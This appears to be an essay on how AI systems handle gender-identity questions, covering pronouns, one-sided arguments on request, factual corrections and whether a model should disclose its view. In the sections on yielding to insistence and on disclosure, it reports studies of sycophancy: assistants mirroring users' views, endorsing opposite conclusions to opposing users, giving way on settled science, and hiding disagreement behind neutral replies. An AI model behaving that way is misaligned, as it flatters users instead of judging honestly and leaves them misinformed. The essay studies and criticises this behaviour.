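The assistant can describe users as they describe themselves and let them choose their own words for other people. Under this rule, it can write "she" for Priya and let another user call Dana "he" without comment. That may look two-faced, but the assistant is following the same rule in both conversations. The rule also lets a woman ask the assistant not to call her "cisgender", and lets another user apply that word to a colleague.

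If the user asks the assistant to refer to Dana as "he" in the email, the harm principle and the user's integrity both favour doing so, because the email goes out under his name. Neither entitles him to help with outing or harassing Dana. Care ethics adds a concern for Dana, who is absent and can't correct the draft, so the assistant has to think about how it would affect her.

Public reason allows an agency to require either the pronouns people ask for or names only, as long as accountable officials make the choice. A perfectionist who values authenticity has a reason to call Priya "she", but that reason doesn't justify changing what someone else believes.

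Repeating a name instead of using a pronoun works in a two-sentence email but would be conspicuous in a three-page reference. Dana might read it as withholding "she", and the user might read it as a refusal to write "he". For longer texts, the assistant should ask before drafting.

### The strongest case for one side

A student asks for the strongest case that a woman is an adult human female.

> *Constructed reply:* English has words such as "doe" and "mare" for the adult females of other species, and "woman" is the only candidate for ours. The definition explains how we can know that a distant ancestor was a woman without knowing how she saw herself. It also gives us a word for the people mistreated because of their sex.

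Another student asks for the strongest case that gender identity makes someone a woman.

> *Constructed reply:* Some communities already use "woman" for anyone who identifies as one, and their members understand each other. This definition includes trans women without treating them as exceptions. It also means nobody can correctly assign a person a gender she doesn't accept.

Each reply leaves out the objections because the student asked for one side. Anthropic says Claude should be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. A gender-critical philosopher and a trans-inclusive one could each check whether the reply about their own view meets this standard.

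Anthropic also measured how often models mentioned opposing views when they answered political prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its replies and Llama 4 in 31%. A high figure isn't always a good sign, because including an opposing view weakens an argument the user asked for. An assistant that adds one to the second student's essay should add one to the first student's too.

No framework forbids this help. Mill's case for discussion comes closest to requiring it, because he wanted opinions argued in earnest. The help also serves a perfectionist's aim of understanding, and public reason permits it because citizens need arguments to deliberate. An agency's housing-claims assistant may turn down both students because essays are not its job, but it may not turn down only one. Care ethics permits the help but calls for attention to its purpose. A student preparing for a debate needs a strong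 argument, but a father who wants to read the same argument to his crying daughter may need a different kind of help.

Arguing a position at a user's request differs from trying to persuade someone who didn't ask. OpenAI approves of a reply that argues for taxes when a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." A user who issues the same challenge about gender has also invited persuasion. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited persuasion and has trained it not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Anthropic doesn't define "unduly". A sensible reading would allow a forceful argument the user requested, but not one that hides known objections when she asks about them.

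### False factual claims from both sides

One user says, "The Supreme Court ruled that trans people have no protection from discrimination in Britain."

> *Constructed reply:* It didn't. The Court held that "sex" in the Equality Act means sex at birth, but the Act still protects trans people under the heading of gender reassignment.

Another says, "A trans woman with a gender recognition certificate counts as a woman under the Equality Act."

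> *Constructed reply:* The Supreme Court held in April 2025 that a certificate doesn't change a person's sex for the purposes of the Act. The Act still protects her from discrimination for being trans.

Both replies correct the user's claim about the law without disputing the user's conception of womanhood. Their tone should also match. If the assistant adds a paragraph about the dangers of misinformation to only one reply, it suggests that only one side needs warning.

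All four frameworks favour correcting a user's factual mistakes. Public reason allows officials to rely on settled facts, perfectionism values understanding, which depends on those facts, and care ethics holds that good care requires competence. The harm principle gives a strong reason to correct anyone who might act on a mistake, such as an employer who thinks he may now dismiss trans staff. Care ethics also affects the timing, since a user who has just lost her job may need to hear first that she can get advice.

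Some claims, such as "Science has proved that trans women are men" and "Science has proved that trans women are women", wrongly mix a fact with a disputed definition. The assistant can report the biology without accepting the definition.

### The six cases by framework

The table treats perfectionism as the view that an assistant should promote users' understanding and independent judgement.

| What the assistant does | Public reason (for a public agency) | Perfectionism | Harm principle | Care ethics |
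|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one definition of "woman" in a sentence | Forbids it | Permits it if the assistant declares its stance and gives reasons | Permits it | Requires attention to what the sentence is for |
| Agrees on demand that trans women are men, or that they are women | Forbids it | Forbids it if the demand is the only reason | Permits it | Forbids it if the aim is only to please |
| Agrees that the sex-based definition is bigotry | Forbids it | Forbids it if the demand is the only reason | Permits it, with concern about the effect at scale | Forbids it if the aim is only to please |
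| Calls a user "she" at her request | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it | Requires it |
| Writes "he" for a trans colleague at the user's request | Permits it if agency policy does | Permits it | Permits it, but forbids outing and harassment | Permits it after considering the colleague |
| Argues one side at full strength on request | Permits it on equal terms | Permits it | Permits it; Mill's case for discussion favours it | Permits it unless the aim is to wound someone |
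| Corrects a false factual claim | Requires it | Requires it | Requires it where the error could cause harm | Requires it, at a suitable moment |

### Yielding to an argument and yielding to insistence

A user who wants agreement may keep asking for it. *Another Word For It*, which the advocacy group LGB Courage Coalition published in August 2026, is one user's account of arguing with Claude about definitions for forty minutes. The writer began by asking what "enby", a slang word for a non-binary person, meant. Claude agreed that there are only two kinds of gamete but treated gender identity as a separate matter. When the writer demanded a definition of "woman" that didn't use the word, Claude answered "an adult human female".

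The writer then asked for a definition based on gender identity, under the same rule. Claude's answer was someone whose sense of self fits the social role that a culture associates with the female sex. It conceded that this definition still depends on the idea of female sex, and that philosophers have pointed out the circularity for years. The writer takes this to show that a model under enough pressure will say "the plain thing instead of the safe thing".

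This is a single unverified anecdote from a group that campaigns on the subject. There is no transcript, and the writer says Claude wrote up the conversation afterwards, so the replies in the essay may not match what Claude first said. The anecdote doesn't show how often Claude answers this way, or whether it would have conceded as much to a user who argued for the opposite conclusion.

The exchange centers on a respectable argument, although the introduction describes a lot of pushing. If Claude answered as the essay reports, it was right to concede something but conceded too much. Its definition depends on the concept of the female sex, but it isn't circular, because it doesn't contain the word "woman" and someone can understand that concept without already knowing what a woman is. A better reply would have admitted the dependence and rejected the charge of circularity.

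The same standard applies when the argument comes from the other side. Suppose an assistant has said that ordinary English supports the sex-based definition, and a user points out that newspapers and schools often use "woman" to include trans women. The assistant should concede that usage is mixed but need not accept that the definition is false.

A good argument gives the assistant a reason that would count just as much if a stranger gave it in a new conversation. Repeating a demand or calling the assistant a coward gives it no such reason. An appeal to popularity falls in between, since "Most people agree with me" is weak evidence about how people use a word but no evidence about chromosomes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models revise their judgements on moral dilemmas, suggests that three things influence whether a model complies: how far the new view is from its own,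 who it thinks holds that view, and how the people pressing it are grouped. It concludes that sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever users say, is part of a broader process by which models update their beliefs. A developer therefore can't remove sycophancy just by making a model stubborn, because the model would then ignore good arguments too.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, vaccines and free will but not gender identity. A second model played a user who agreed with a claim, opposed it or was undecided, and each conversation ran for five turns. In one set of conversations the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in the other the user argued a case without ever asking. The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic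 on a topic if it ended by endorsing the claim to the user who agreed with it and rejecting it to the user who opposed it.

The median assistant did this on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. In a debate about abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 eventually told a user who favoured decriminalisation that it would "stop playing devil's advocate". Some assistants even gave way on vaccines, climate change and evolution, where the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side.

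An assistant has already learned both sides' arguments from its training text, so hearing only one side in a conversation is a poor reason to move towards it. If it ends up agreeing with opposite conclusions in two conversations, it can't be judging both cases on their merits. The researchers also varied the model that played the user. Better arguers seemed to be more persuasive only when the assistant began with an opinion. When it began neutral, it gave way to weaker arguers too. This is a problem for the report-the-dispute rule, which asks the assistant to begin neutral, though nobody has shown that the result holds for gender or in English.

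When users argued, Llama 4 Maverick mirrored their views on 95% of topics and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 8%, so developers can train models to resist this pressure. Haiku's rate was low partly because it opposed the user, whichever side the user took, on up to a fifth of topics. That is no better a way to respond to arguments than agreeing with everyone.

Other experiments come closer to separating the effect of insistence from the effect of argument. *SWAY* (2026) compares how much models agree with a stance when a prompt's wording nudges them towards or away from it. Six models mostly agreed more when nudged towards the stance, on moral judgements, preferences and open debates, even though the nudges contained no argument. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models gave consistent answers when researchers repeated a question, but their answers shifted when the prompt included arguments, and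 they sometimes reversed their position on questions about punishment and civil obedience.

An assistant can hold its position without being cold. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates engaging with a user's view from deferring to it. For example, the assistant can engage with the argument about gender identity by saying "You're right that the definition depends on the idea of female sex" without accepting the user's conclusion. If the assistant does change its answer, it should name the reason. A developer can then present that reason alone in a new conversation. If the assistant still gives its original answer there, the user's persistence probably caused the change.

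### Whether a model should disclose its view

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but for questions of honesty a practical test is enough. A model has a view if it gives the same answer whoever asks and however they argue. Nogueira and colleagues used a slightly looser version of this test and found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a position on 55% of their topics. A model with such a position misleads people if it says it has no opinion.

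OpenAI lists "I don't have any opinions on that" among the acceptable replies to a question about affirmative action. It also tells its models not to tell white lies and, by default, not to withhold information that would materially change what a user believes. These instructions are consistent only if the model has no stable leaning on the question. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic also forbids white lies and wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share an opinion while admitting that it has one, which is the more honest way to withhold it.

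A reply that takes no side can also conceal a disagreement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent evaluations of people's posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. For posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, the independent evaluations were usually mixed, and about 14% disagreed with the post. When the replies differed from these evaluations, they either fully endorsed the opinion or took no stance. A user who gets a reply that takes no stance can't tell whether the model would have disagreed with her in an independent evaluation.

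There are good reasons for a model not to state its view of womanhood, even if it has one. The view comes from its training text and raters, so it adds little to the arguments, and some users will treat it as an expert's verdict. Repeating one opinion to hundreds of millions of people could also narrow public debate. The main reason to disclose is that users can then discount a bias they would otherwise miss. Under public reason, an official assistant should decline, as a clerk would. Mill and the perfectionists would let a private developer choose disclosure, provided the assistant gives its reasons and is willing to argue the other side. For a general-purpose product, declining openly is the better default, because a user who wants to judge for herself needs the arguments more than the model's conclusion.

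Declining is harder when the question is personal. A trans woman asks, "Do you think I'm a woman?"

> *Constructed reply:* I'll call you "she", as you asked. People disagree about what makes someone a woman, and I don't give a verdict on that for anyone. Did something happen today that made you ask?

She may hear this as a no, and a friend might say yes. But if the assistant says yes to her and tells a gender-critical user that it takes no side, it has misled one of them. An assistant with a declared identity-based stance can honestly say yes, and one with a declared sex-based stance would have to say no or decline. The assistant should show the same restraint with a woman who says she has no gender identity and asks whether it thinks she has one. It can explain why some people believe everyone has one, and go on describing her as she describes herself.

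An assistant that doesn't state its view can still favor one side through its vocabulary. If it always writes "assigned at birth", or always writes "biological male", it shouldn't claim to be neutral. Honesty requires it to describe its known wording habits when a user asks, and to mention them unasked when they change the user's own text.

In a constructed example, a user asks, "Are you biased about this?" and the model replies, "I probably am in some ways. I normally use the pronouns people ask for and write 'trans woman' as two words, and some gender-critical writers object to both. I may have other habits that I can't detect. I can use different terms in your text if you prefer."

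The model can report only what somebody has found out about its leanings. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model asked to analyse its own bias may amplify that bias, so outside testing is safer. They propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a system's leanings along several dimensions, explain where they might come from, and differ by country and language. For gender, the label could record which pronoun the assistant chooses when a user gives none, which words the assistant uses for a person's sex at birth, and how often it defines "woman" without mentioning the dispute.

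Telling users about a model's bias would not make the bias harmless. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. A developer that advertises its assistant as impartial but has measured a bias in it should therefore try to reduce the bias as well as disclose it.
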